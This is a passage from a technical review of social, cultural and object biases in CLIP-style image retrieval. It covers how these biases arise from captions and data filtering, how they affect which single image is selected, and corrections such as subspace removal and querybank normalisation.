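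The captions for these people also differ. Among pictures whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole dataset. The share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times as high. The shares of White and East Asian people were 22% lower. An encoder trained on these pairs can learn to associate a person's appearance with crime words, much as it associates snow with "polar bear".

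Girrbach and colleagues then tested how closely a CLIP model trained on this data follows such patterns. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the captions that contained the word and calculated the share of women among pictures that showed only women or only men. They compared this with the model's own association between the word c and gender:

d(c) = (mean similarity of c to pictures of women − mean similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

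A straight line through the points explained 57% to 71% of the variation in d, depending on which photographs represented women and men. The fit was best with photographs from LAION. The results were similar across 12 CLIP models. The test was inconclusive for race because too few captions combined the words with people who were not White.

The 57% to 71% range measures how well the dataset predicts which words lean more towards women than others, not how much of the bias the data caused. If a model scored pictures of men higher by the same amount for every word, the fit would be just as good, because the line would only move down. The same is true if the model doubled every difference in the data. The result is strong evidence that co-occurrence in captions shapes the pattern of gender bias, but little evidence about the total amount.

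A modest value of d can have a large effect on search results. Suppose a search for "sailor" scores 10,000 portraits, half of women and half of men, and each group's scores follow a bell curve. If d is −0.5, men's average score is half a standard deviation higher, but the two curves still mostly overlap. About 80 of the first 100 results would nevertheless show men, because a small shift in the average matters most at the extreme end of the curve. Among the first 1,000 results, about 72% would show men. The same model therefore has a skew of 0.47 at K = 100 and 0.36 at K = 1,000.

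### When CLIP chooses the next model's data

LAION-400M includes only image-text pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, so it is not a neutral sample of the web. DataComp's creators kept the top 30% of pairs for their own public dataset, which meant a threshold of 0.243 with a ViT-L/14. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this filtering on 12.8 million unfiltered DataComp pairs to find out what it removes.

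A group's share after filtering depends on how its pass rate compares with the average:

new share = old share × group's pass rate / average pass rate

In about 11,000 pictures with a single face, software identified 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The share of men changed less than those figures suggest, rising from 58.7% to 62.1%. Out of every 1,000 such pictures, about 587 showed men and 413 showed women. The filter kept about 168 of the men's pictures and 102 of the women's, a difference in pass rates of only 3.8 percentage points.

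Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification: a group that starts with fewer pictures also loses a larger share of them. The pattern holds for gender overall. It also holds among people under 20, where girls and young women were more common than boys and young men and their pictures passed more often. It does not hold consistently for race. When Hong and colleagues used CLIP's own embeddings to group faces by race, White people were by far the largest group but had the second-lowest pass rate, above only Asian people. Black people had the highest pass rate.

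Text with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the similarity filter much less often than text with other identity words. This may be because these words often describe something a photograph does not show, so an accurate caption can still get a low similarity score.

The effect on languages was larger. English made up 35.5% of the texts and passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% for all texts, so filtering would raise its share to about 57%. Pairs from non-Western web domains passed less often than those from Western ones. When Hong and colleagues considered only English texts, the regional differences shrank and sometimes disappeared. Language therefore probably explains much of the regional exclusion, because CLIP learned mainly from English and cannot recognise a good match between a picture and a Thai caption.

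Texts with "career" or "technology" also passed the threshold more often when they contained words for men than when they contained words for women. If a filter keeps more of the male examples for such a word, men will make up a larger share of that word's examples in the filtered data than in the original collection, and Girrbach and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on the filtered data will learn this association. This filtering also makes it harder to compare CLIP with OpenCLIP, because CLIP had already been used to filter OpenCLIP's supposedly separate data.

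Some websites write more accurate descriptions than others, and groups may be unevenly spread across them. This may explain the differences in pass rates without CLIP penalising any group for its appearance. Whatever the cause, the differences have the same effect on the makeup of the next training set. Stricter filtering went with smaller drops in the CounterAnimal test, so simply ending filtering is not the answer, even though a filter that improves the recognition of animals can still reduce the variety of people and places.

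### Searching in another language

In *Evaluating Perspectival Biases in Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Saengsukhiran, Chomphooyod and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of bias that can arise when a model trained mostly on English is given a query in Thai or Japanese.

**Prevalence bias** favors texts in widely used languages. When a model retrieves captions for a picture, it may rank an English caption above equally good ones in Japanese and Thai. Saengsukhiran and colleagues measured this bias on captions in 36 languages, using a score that is 0 when all languages appear equally often. Over the first 99 results, CLIP scored 13.6, while a model with a text encoder trained to match CLIP-type embeddings across languages scored 2.0.

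**Association bias** favors pictures from the culture linked to the query's language. In one example, the Japanese word for "necklace" had a higher similarity to a picture of Japanese masks than to one of a Kenyan necklace.

To measure association bias, Saengsukhiran and colleagues collected 11,724 pictures of 138 everyday concepts, such as trains and weddings, from 16 countries. For each query, a model chose among a picture of the right concept from another culture, a picture of the wrong concept from the culture of the query's language, and an unrelated picture.

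| Model | Right thing | Matching culture only | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 51.2% | 40.8% | 8.0% |
| XLM-R-L/14 (multilingual text encoder) | 85.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| GME-Qwen2-7B (built on a language model) | 84.6% | 11.3% | 4.1% |

CLIP would make this error less often in an ordinary search, because the pool would usually contain pictures that match both the object and the culture, which the test deliberately excluded. The multilingual model's developers adapted its text encoder to a fixed image encoder, so its low error rate suggests that CLIP's errors come mainly from how poorly it represents the query's meaning. If the text encoder has not learned the Japanese word for "necklace" but has learned that Japanese characters tend to accompany pictures from Japan, it can use only the script to match the query to a picture.

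Models that understand the word can still have a weaker form of the bias. In a second test, the query named an object and a country, such as "train of Japan" written in Thai, and the model chose among six pictures. GME-Qwen2-7B picked the right object from the named country in 59.8% of cases, but in 20.8% it picked the right object from the culture of the query's language, such as a Thai train. The multilingual XLM-R-L/14 made this mistake in 7.2% of cases.

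Whether a preference for Thai trains is a bias depends on the query. Someone who types only "train" in Thai may well want a local one, and trains from all over the world would not necessarily be better results for that person. When someone searches for a Japanese train, the same preference leads to a wrong result.

### Removing a subspace from the embeddings

If gender influences a ranking through certain directions in the embedding space, a search operator can remove those directions without training the model again. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, do this in four steps:

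1. They train a linear classifier to predict gender from picture embeddings. Its weights show which direction in the space separates men from women.
2. They remove that direction from every embedding. For an embedding x and a direction u of length 1, the result is x − (x · u)u.
3. They train a new classifier on what remains and repeat the process. In the search tests they removed five directions.
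4. They add back a fixed amount along the removed directions, taken from the average of pictures whose gender a classifier found hard to predict.

In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers, the first of which represents gender. A picture of a male doctor has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), a picture of a female doctor has (−0.6, 0.8), and the query "a doctor" has (0.28, 0.96). The man's picture scores 0.94 and the woman's 0.60. With the first number removed, both score 0.77. The fixed amount from the last step is the same for every picture, so it cannot restore the difference.

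Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 Flickr30K photographs, using captions they had rewritten to remove references to gender. Their skew measure compares the first 100 results with the pool and ignores the direction of any difference.

| Model | Skew@100 before | Skew@100 after | Recall@1 before | Recall@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.188 | 0.118 | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.172 | 0.070 | 58.9% | 59.7% |
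| XVLM | 0.236 | 0.186 | 80.8% | 79.1% |

In an evenly split pool, a skew of 0.172 would mean about 58 pictures of one gender and 42 of the other, and 0.070 would mean about 53 and 47. Recall@10 changed by no more than 0.3 points in any model. An older method, which replaces the 100 numbers most useful for predicting gender, reduced the skew of ViT-B/32 to 0.074. The new method's lead with ViT-B/32 means little because the skew varied so much between runs. Its advantage was clearer with ResNet-50, where the older method reduced the skew only to 0.141.

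Removing five directions leaves some information about gender. On FairFace portraits, it lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 94.7% to 67.7%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. Removing more directions affects other information too. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions for race, a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell to 68.3%.

Results on the rewritten captions do not show the correction's most obvious drawback, which is that the search can no longer distinguish men from women when a query specifies gender. In the example with two doctors, the query "a female doctor" might have the embedding (−0.6, 0.8), which gives the woman a score of 1 and the man 0.28. After the correction, both score 0.64. An operator could keep both sets of embeddings and use the corrected ones only for queries that do not mention gender, but would then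 need a reliable way to recognise those queries.

### Which shares should the results match?

Measuring skew requires choosing a desired share for each group, and researchers disagree about what that share should be. For example, if women appeared in 30 of the first 100 pictures for an occupation, they would be overrepresented compared with a pool where they appear in 20% of that occupation's pictures, but underrepresented compared with a workforce where they hold 40% of the jobs.

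| Desired share of women | Skew for women | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool, 20% | 0.41 | Women are overrepresented |
| Share of the workforce, 40% | −0.29 | Women are underrepresented |
| Equal shares, 50% | −0.51 | Women are strongly underrepresented |

*From Global to Local* (2025) compares CLIP's results with the pool of images being searched. The LinkedIn work bases its target on the candidates who qualify for a particular search, so if 32,000 men and 48,000 women qualify, the desired shares are 40% and 60%. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) compares results with the overall population. Lazzaro and colleagues argue that a search system should treat groups fairly whatever its pool contains, and point out that operators often do not know what it contains. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) tests CLIP on pools with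 equal numbers of men and women, so it does not have to choose between matching the pool and giving equal shares.

These targets suit different purposes. Comparing results with the pool shows whether a model adds skew, provided that the pool includes only pictures that fit the query. But matching the pool is a poor rule for what people should see, because the pool may already reflect who was photographed, who wrote the captions and what a filter removed. Matching the population corrects for some of this, but someone has to decide whether the relevant population is a profession, a country or the world. It can also preserve an existing inequality in the workforce. Equal shares are simple and require no statistics about the pool, but they are harder to justify when there are many groups of very different sizes, and they make no sense when the query itself names a group.

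The choice of target also depends on how many pictures are shown. A page of 100 results can come close to any of these targets. If a program picks a single picture from a photo library or a set of AI-generated candidates, and each picture shows one person, it can show only one group at a time, so its skew becomes visible only over many queries.

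## When does a bias decide which of several images is picked?

A bias decides which image is picked when it is larger than the lead another image would have had without it. This depends mainly on how close the images' scores are and how much those scores vary for other reasons.

### A toy calculation

Suppose two photographs fit a query equally well. Each gets the same average score plus noise, which stands for the effect of everything else in the picture. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s and independent for the two photographs. One photograph also gains a fixed offset d, for example from a background that the model associates with the query.

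The difference between the two scores then follows a bell curve with an average of d. Its standard deviation is s√2, because the variances of the two noises add up (s² + s² = 2s²). The photograph with the offset wins whenever the difference is above zero, which has the probability

P = Φ(d / (s√2))

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve's area that lies below a given value. With an offset of 0.01, the favored photograph wins Φ(0.71), or 76%, of the time when s is 0.01, and Φ(0.24), or 59%, of the time when s is 0.03. Without the offset, each photograph would win half the time.

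CLIP always gives the same picture and query the same score, so the noise is not randomness in the computer. A probability of 76% means that across many such pairs, the photograph with the offset scores higher in about 76 out of 100. By the same formula, ALIGN's 54% preference for AI-generated pictures corresponds to an offset of only about 0.14 standard deviations.

Real photographs often share much of their noise. Two pictures of the same street corner have similar buildings, light and framing, so most of these effects cancel when the scores are compared. If r is the correlation between the noise in the two scores, the standard deviation of their difference is s√(2(1 − r)). With r at 0.9, the image favored by an offset of 0.01 is picked 77% of the time, even when s is 0.03. A small bias can therefore decide between near-duplicates even when scores vary widely across the collection.

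### When one candidate fits better

Now let the photograph without the offset fit the query better, which raises its average score. With d and s both at 0.01, the other photograph wins this often:

| Lead of the better photograph | Other wins without offset | Other wins with offset | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 76% | 26 points |
| 0.01 | 24% | 50% | 26 points |
| 0.02 | 8% | 24% | 16 points |
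| 0.05 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |

The offset has a large effect when the candidates are closely matched and almost none when one is clearly better. In the first row, as with the daylight photographs, both pictures are equally suitable, so the offset doesn't reduce relevance. In the second and third rows, the offset makes the results less relevant.

### One result instead of ten

As in the search for "sailor", an offset matters most among the highest scores, so it has the largest effect when only the top picture is returned. If half of 100 equally suitable photographs gain an offset of one standard deviation of the noise, that half fills about 69% of the first 50 places and 87% of the first ten, and takes first place in about 94% of searches.

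Someone who looks through ten results will usually find one or two pictures from the other group, but a program that takes only the first result will usually return none. With the same offset, the chance that the top picture comes from the favored group rises from 76% with two candidates to 86% with ten and 94% with 100. Generating more pictures and keeping the one with the highest score can therefore reduce variety.

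### An audit of the pictures that models pick

Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, tested this kind of selection on AI-generated pictures. The 300 prompts described scenes from ten countries, such as "Chilean family lunch, children eagerly finishing homemade pastel de choclo". Each prompt had three or four pictures from different image generators. People had already rated each picture's fit to its prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1, and Seo averaged their ratings.

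One selector, CLIP, returned the picture with the highest cosine similarity to the prompt. Another, Alibaba's four-billion-parameter multimodal language model Qwen3-VL-4B, received the prompt and all the pictures and selected one to return. Seo calls a model in this role a judge. Neither selector had access to the human ratings.

The main measure is regret, the rating that a selector gives up by not choosing the best picture:

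regret = rating of the best-rated candidate − rating of the returned picture

The three pictures of the Chilean lunch had ratings of 0, 0.50 and 0.83. Returning the second gives a regret of 0.33, and choosing at random gives an average regret of 0.39. These are the averages over all prompts, with the change in stereotypes compared with random choice:

| Selector | Regret | Returned picture below the pool's average | Change in stereotype rate |
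|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.199 | 43.1% | |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.130 | 28.0% | +0.026 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.136 | 32.0% | +0.003 |
| Qwen 4B | 0.160 | 36.3% | +0.023 |
| Qwen 4B, vote over three orders | 0.135 | 31.7% | +0.007 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.102 | 24.0% | +0.016 |

CLIP ViT-L/14 achieved about 35% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector could have made. The smaller Qwen model achieved 20% and the larger one 49%. These shares are rough, because each picture had only a few ratings and the best-rated picture may have ranked first partly by luck.

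CLIP ViT-L/14 and the smaller Qwen model picked the same image for 49.0% of the prompts, compared with 27.8% expected by chance. These shared picks were rated on average 0.099 higher than a random choice. For the other prompts, Qwen's picks were no better than random, while CLIP's were rated about 0.04 higher than random, as the overall averages imply.

Qwen's main weakness was its sensitivity to the order of the pictures. It chose the first one in 48.8% of cases, and its choice changed for 59.7% of prompts when Seo rearranged the same pictures. For the Chilean lunch, it always chose the first picture, so the rating of the returned image could be 0, 0.50 or 0.83 depending on which picture came first. The order mattered somewhat more when the candidates were close, as in the toy calculation. The choice changed for 62.8% of prompts in the group with the smallest rating differences and 53.6%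 in the group with the largest. CLIP can't have this bias because it scores each picture separately. The larger Qwen model chose the first picture no more often than chance, but reordering still changed its choice for 43.0% of prompts.

### Stereotypes among equally good pictures

The raters had also marked pictures they considered stereotyped. If the returned picture were chosen at random, an average of 12.5% of raters would have marked it. With CLIP ViT-L/14, the average was about 15.1% (95% confidence interval for the increase: 0.6 to 4.6 percentage points).

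CLIP ViT-B/32 had almost the same regret but no detectable increase in stereotypes. Seo concludes that the effect depends on the image encoder, but the evidence for a difference is weak because the encoders' intervals overlap. Regret alone is not enough to judge a selector, since two selectors can satisfy requests about equally well and still differ in what else they favor.

Most of Qwen's increase came from pictures by one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which had the highest stereotype rate. Qwen chose this generator for 41.3% of prompts in the original order, but in only 17.6% of cases over all three orders. Its pictures probably often came first in the original order, so Qwen's tendency to pick the first picture favored that generator's style. The increase was no longer detectable when Qwen chose three times, with the pictures in different orders, and the majority choice was used.

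The increase was also larger when several pictures tied for the best rating (3.8 points) than when one was clearly best (1.4 points). The toy calculation predicts this difference, although the two intervals overlap.

Images chosen by CLIP left out fewer things that the prompt explicitly asked for than randomly chosen images did. They did no better than random choices on things that the raters expected but the prompt did not mention. Qwen's choices improved on both. CLIP's pattern fits its training, which rewards a match with what a caption states.

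### The same photographs with different winners

A query often only partly specifies the criterion for choosing between pictures. Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences*, show how much the choice can depend on that criterion. They compared one photograph of a car with four others, using versions of CLIP trained on different criteria: car model, color and lighting, pose and viewpoint, and background. A different photograph came first under each criterion. In a similar test with dogs, one photograph came first on both breed and color, and another on both pose and background.

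Ghiasvand and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate the method, so they do not show how often the chosen image changes. The queries were also pictures, not sentences. But the examples do show that the same choice from the same candidates can be right under one criterion and wrong under another.

The method works as follows:

1. A multimodal language model rates pairs of photographs from 1 to 9 on one criterion, such as color and lighting, and is told to ignore everything else. The photographs are in groups of 32, so each group has 496 pairs.
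2. The ratings become similarities from 0 to 1. Where the model's probabilities are available, the method averages over the possible digits. A 60% chance of "7" and a 40% chance of "8" give a rating of 7.4 and a similarity of 0.80.
3. A mathematical correction makes the similarities in each group consistent with each other.
4. Training adjusts CLIP until the similarities between its own picture embeddings match these targets. A second term in the loss penalises changes in how CLIP matches pictures to 1,000 category names.

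The third step is necessary because the ratings can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between A and B, 0.9 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. If these were cosines, B would be 26 degrees from both A and C, so A and C could be at most 52 degrees apart and their cosine would have to be at least 0.62. The correction changes the three values to about 0.73, 0.73 and 0.06, which can all hold at once. Mathematicians call a consistent table of similarities like this a kernel, which gives the method its name.

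To measure the result, Ghiasvand and colleagues ranked pairs of new photographs by similarity and compared the ranking with the language model's. The table gives the rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Each figure for a steered model comes from the version trained on that criterion.

| Criterion | Cars, CLIP | Cars, steered | Dogs, CLIP | Dogs, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
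| Car model or dog breed | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Color and lighting | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Pose and viewpoint | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Background | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.92 |

Which visual features most affect ordinary CLIP's similarity scores depends on the kind of object being compared. For cars, the scores follow the model of car much more closely than the background. For dogs, they follow pose and viewpoint more closely than breed. Object bias measured across very different objects is therefore a poor guide to which of two dog images CLIP will rank higher.

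The same language model supplied both the training targets and the test ratings, so the steered models' high scores mainly show that they learned its judgments. The gains were smaller in a test on bird photographs with human labels. NDCG@10 rose from 0.346 to 0.386 for wing color, from 0.500 to 0.520 for bill shape and from 0.523 to 0.557 for breast pattern. Training on wing color also lowered the score for bill shape to 0.473.

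A steered model needs no language model at search time, and an operator can store its embeddings as usual. However, each new criterion needs new ratings and more training, so the operator has to know in advance which criteria will matter.

### Counting hubs

Some pictures, called hubs, rank high for so many different queries that a preference for one kind of content can't easily explain it. Researchers find hubs by running many queries and counting how often each picture appears in the top k results, a number called its k-occurrence.

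COCO's 5,000 test photographs have about 25,000 captions. If each caption retrieves ten photographs, each photograph appears about 50 times on average. A photograph that appears 500 times is a strong hub, and one that never appears is an anti-hub. The usual measure of this imbalance is the skewness of the counts, which is zero when they spread evenly on both sides of the average and positive when a few photographs have very high counts. *Balance Act* (Wang, Jian and Xue, 2023) reports a skewness of 2.71 for CLIP on COCO.

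*TowerBridge* (2026) defines hubs as roughly the top 5% of pictures by k-occurrence. Across 21 CLIP models, hubs made up a median of 28.1% of the wrong first results on COCO. Some excess over 5% is inevitable, because a picture that appears often has more chances to be a wrong first result. Editing the models' weights lowered the figure to 18.7% when the same pictures were counted as hubs.

The geometry of the embeddings offers a partial explanation. If x is a picture's embedding and q₁ to q_M are the embeddings of M queries, the picture's average score is

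(1/M) Σᵢ x · qᵢ = x · q̄

where q̄ is the average query embedding. A picture that points more towards q̄ than the others do has a higher average score, so it starts with an advantage before anyone types a particular query. This is the offset d of the toy calculation, except that it applies to all queries at once. Wang and colleagues prove a related result, that under certain assumptions points near the centre of the data are more likely to be hubs. But a picture can also be a hub for only one group of queries, and researchers still disagree about the underlying cause.

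Text labels can become hubs in the same way when CLIP classifies pictures. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) finds that correcting the modality gap can add an amount to each label's score that doesn't depend on the picture. In one test, the rank correlation between this amount and how often CLIP chose the label was 0.83.

### Querybank normalisation

If a hub's advantage is roughly the same for all queries, a search system can estimate it and remove it. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, do this without training the model again:

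1. They collect a bank of sample queries, such as captions from a training set.
2. They score every picture in the collection against every query in the bank and store the results.
3. When a new query arrives, they calculate its ordinary similarity s to each picture.
4. They divide exp(βs) by the sum of exp(βp) over the picture's stored scores p, and rank the pictures by the result. The number β sets how strongly high scores count, and they use 20.

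Here is an invented example with three queries in the bank and a new query, "a bicycle". The hub does not show a bicycle.

| Picture | "A bicycle" | Bank: "a dog on grass" | Bank: "a bowl of soup" | Bank: "a bicycle by a wall" | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 403 / 931 = 0.43 |
| Bicycle | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 270 / 315 = 0.86 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 20 / 433 = 0.05 |

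The hub has the highest ordinary score but also scores high with everything in the bank, so the bicycle moves ahead of it. Taking the logarithm of the normalised score and dividing by β leaves the order unchanged and gives

s − (1/β) log Σ exp(βp)

The second term depends only on the picture and the bank. The method therefore subtracts a fixed amount from each picture's score, here 0.34 for the hub and 0.29 for the bicycle.

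Bogolin and colleagues used a version of this method to raise the Recall@1 of a smaller CLIP model on COCO from 30.3% to 34.8%. Wang and colleagues added a bank of pictures, reasoning that hubs tend to be close to other pictures as well as to queries. In their test, Recall@1 was 35.2% with only the query bank and 37.9% with both banks. Skewness fell from 2.71 to 0.90 with one bank and to 0.42 with both.

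The query bank did not improve retrieval on every collection. On Flickr30K, it lowered CLIP's Recall@1 from 59.0% to 57.8%. Wang and colleagues also point out that a model with low skewness can still be poor at retrieval. For example, a model that ranked pictures at random would have few hubs.

### A bank that does not fit the collection

The bank does not have to contain the queries that people will later type. In a video search test by Bogolin and colleagues, Recall@1 was 14.9% without a bank, 17.3% with a bank of 60,000 training captions, and 17.5% with a bank of the test queries. But the bank's queries have to retrieve enough of the collection for its hubs to be identified. With a bank of 5,000 film scene descriptions, Recall@1 fell to 11.6% because those queries retrieved only a small part of the collection.

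Their remedy is to apply the correction only when the picture or video that ranks first without it also came first for at least one query in the bank. With the film descriptions, this version scored 14.9%, the same as no correction. With a bank of 5,000 captions from the right collection, it scored 17.0%, close to the 17.1% from always applying the correction. It also avoided the loss on Flickr30K, with a Recall@1 of 59.0%.

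### Useful hubs and unearned ones

A picture can appear often because it suits many queries. In the example above, the hub would have the same scores if it showed a dog on grass, a bowl of soup and a bicycle by a wall. The correction would push it down just as far, although it would then be a good answer to all four queries.

To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check whether the picture fits the queries that return it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeighborRetr*, use a division of each picture's k-occurrence into good and bad appearances, depending on whether the picture is relevant. Here are two invented pictures with the same total:

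| Picture | Queries that return it | Queries it fits | Queries it does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy square with cyclists, dogs and a café | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| Blurred picture of an empty room | 200 | 10 | 190 |

The square is a good hub, and the room is a bad one. COCO's incomplete labels can make both look bad.

Lin and colleagues counted how often CLIP placed each picture among the first 15 results for ECCV Caption's queries. A few pictures, called hubs, appeared extremely often, while many hardly ever appeared. Pictures that seemed to fit the query generally had lower counts than the most frequent hubs, so the largest hubs were mostly poor matches. However, they estimated fit from the similarity between captions, measured with CLIP's own text encoder. If the encoder wrongly rates two captions as similar, a hub that is a poor match can look like a good one.

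COCO may also exaggerate the benefit of removing hubs. Each of its photographs is the correct answer to the same number of captions, so a method that spreads results evenly over the collection has an advantage. In ordinary use, thousands of people may search for something that one picture shows best, while no one searches for what another picture shows.

Hubs can also contribute to social bias. *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (2024) uses a simpler correction, which subtracts from each picture's score a multiple of its average similarity to the closest queries in a bank. In searches for occupations, this reduced the surplus of men among CLIP's first six results from 34.8% to 7.2%, which means the share of men fell from about 67% to 54%. The correction subtracts the same amount from a picture's score for every occupation, so the original preference for men probably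 came partly from certain pictures scoring higher in general. Some of the improvement may also come from the choice of bank, because if it contains many captions about men, they could raise the amount subtracted from pictures of men.

### What people choose

There seems to be no direct evidence that object or scene biases in CLIP-type models change which image people choose. The tests with animals on unusual backgrounds measure whether a model identifies the animal. Seo's audit uses human ratings of images, but nobody in it was searching for an image or had to use the one returned. Pinterest's online test counted people's actions, but it evaluated a whole new source of results, so it cannot show the effect of a particular background or object.

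Some researchers have studied the choices language models make when acting as shoppers. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) changes the setting of a product photograph but not the product, and asks a model which of two products it would recommend. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), a yellow frame around one product on a shelf made models choose it 4.4 to 5.8 times as often. These results show that presentation can change a model's decision, but not that people would respond as strongly. These models also compare pictures directly, whereas CLIP scores each picture separately.

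Search logs can't easily show whether people chose a picture because they preferred it or because it came first. An experiment could test this with pairs of photographs that independent raters consider equally suitable, such as the same bicycle on a street and in a living room. The search engine would show some users the model's order and others the reverse. If users favored the street photograph only when it came first, the ranking would be responsible, but if they favored it equally in both positions, the cause would be their own preference. To measure the effect of automatic selection, the experiment would also need a group who received only the top picture and could accept it or ask for another.

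## What can be changed in the data, the query or the ranking step?

An operator whose search keeps favoring the wrong pictures can change the encoders' training data, the query, or the step that turns scores into a ranking. The corrections described so far, for off-centre objects, backgrounds, gender and hubs, work on an already trained model. They can rebalance what the model extracts from a picture, but they can't add a detail it never learned to represent.

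### Choosing the training data

For an operator choosing among existing encoders, the training data is a better guide to bias than the size of the model. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 CLIP-type models on two tasks with misleading cues. One was to recognise blonde hair in the CelebA portraits of celebrities, few of whom are blonde men. The other was UrbanCars, this time with two misleading cues at once, so that a city car might stand on a country road beside a cow. These are the rank correlations across models:

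| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst UrbanCars group. The drop was inconsistent, with the larger model doing better on that group in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy. A SigLIP model and a MetaCLIP 2 model both scored about 83% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 86.4% and 31.2%, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%.

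Selecting the data carefully also seems to help. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set of about two billion pairs, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on a web collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but the two sets of models also differed in design. In seven groups of models that differed only in training data, curated and larger datasets again tended to give better results.

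CounterAnimal, by contrast, found smaller drops in accuracy in larger models. The difference may come from the second misleading cue in UrbanCars or from its artificial scenes, which paste cars and objects onto backgrounds. Neither test involves a search. An operator who switches to a better encoder has to re-encode the whole collection, and the new encoder can still carry social biases that filtering added to its training data.

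### Fuller captions

If object bias comes partly from what captions leave out, fuller captions should reduce it, as they did in the experiments with handwritten digits. AI models can now write such captions for millions of pictures. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier result in which CLIP did better after training on 12 million pictures with AI-written captions than on a billion with their original web text. But a captioning model has its own biases, so if it seldom describes the weather, generating more captions with it won't fill that gap.

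Longer captions also bring a new problem, because they usually begin with a summary that a model can rely on instead of learning from the rest. CLIP's text encoder takes at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words), or three to four sentences. Long-CLIP extends the limit to 248 and trains CLIP further on 1.2 million pictures with long AI-written descriptions, matching each picture with both the full description and its first sentence. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could do well in this training by relying on that first sentence. On DOCCI, a set of photographs with long human-written descriptions, the average cosine similarity between a photograph and its description was even higher for the summary alone (0.320) than for the whole description (0.308). Removing the summary lowered Long-CLIP's Recall@1 by 17.1 points, and swapping it with the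 fourth sentence lowered it by 9.7 points.

Their remedy, DeBias-CLIP, changes only the short caption that Long-CLIP uses alongside the full description:

1. It removes the opening summary.
2. It picks a random number of the remaining sentences and puts them in random order.
3. It adds empty tokens in front of them, so that the model also learns from words in later positions.

The training loss is a weighted average of the losses for the short and the full caption. A weight of 0.1 on the short-caption loss gave the best compromise between short and long queries. The table shows text-to-image Recall@1 with a ViT-B/16 encoder.

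| Test | Query | CLIP | Long-CLIP | Long-CLIP, trained longer | DeBias-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban1k | Long | 53.4% | 79.5% | 82.7% | 93.0% |
| DOCCI | Long | 57.1% | 71.4% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| COCO | Short | 32.7% | 40.4% | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| Flickr30K, full set | Short | 24.7% | 34.1% | 33.9% | 36.6% |

The fifth column matters because DeBias-CLIP was trained for three passes over the data and the original Long-CLIP for one. The longer training accounts for nearly half of the gain over Long-CLIP on DOCCI and almost none of the gain on COCO, which is small. With a ViT-L/14 encoder, DeBias-CLIP raised Recall@1 from 78.6% to 85.6% on DOCCI and from 46.3% to 48.1% on COCO, where another method, SmartCLIP, reached 48.5%.

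Most of the benefit on long queries came from the first step, removing the summary, which raised Recall@1 on Urban1k from 82.7% to 92.6%. The other two steps together added only 0.4 points, though they helped slightly more with short queries.

The training used only four graphics processors and added no parameters. DeBias-CLIP also depends less on sentence order. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered its DOCCI score by 3.5 points when it started from OpenAI's CLIP, but by 6.1 points when it started from SigLIP and 6.5 from SigLIP 2. A two-word search query has no later sentences for the model to use. Lavoie and colleagues did not test whether the image encoder became any less biased towards large objects, central positions or familiar backgrounds.

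A model that retrieves long texts better is not always less biased. TULIP, another extension of CLIP, encodes word positions differently and beats Long-CLIP on Urban1k. Yet in Wu and Albreiki's masking test, moving the opening part of a caption from the first position to the third lowered TULIP's Recall@1 from 66% to 6.5%, but Long-CLIP's only from 58.2% to 48.5%.

### Asking a question about each picture

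Some models, unlike CLIP, can embed a picture and a text together, which offers another way to bring out a neglected detail. Li and colleagues, who built the COCO-Facet test, call these joint embeddings promptable embeddings. For queries about the time of day, for example, GPT-4o writes one question about the time of day in a picture. The system then embeds every candidate picture together with that question and compares the results with the query as usual.

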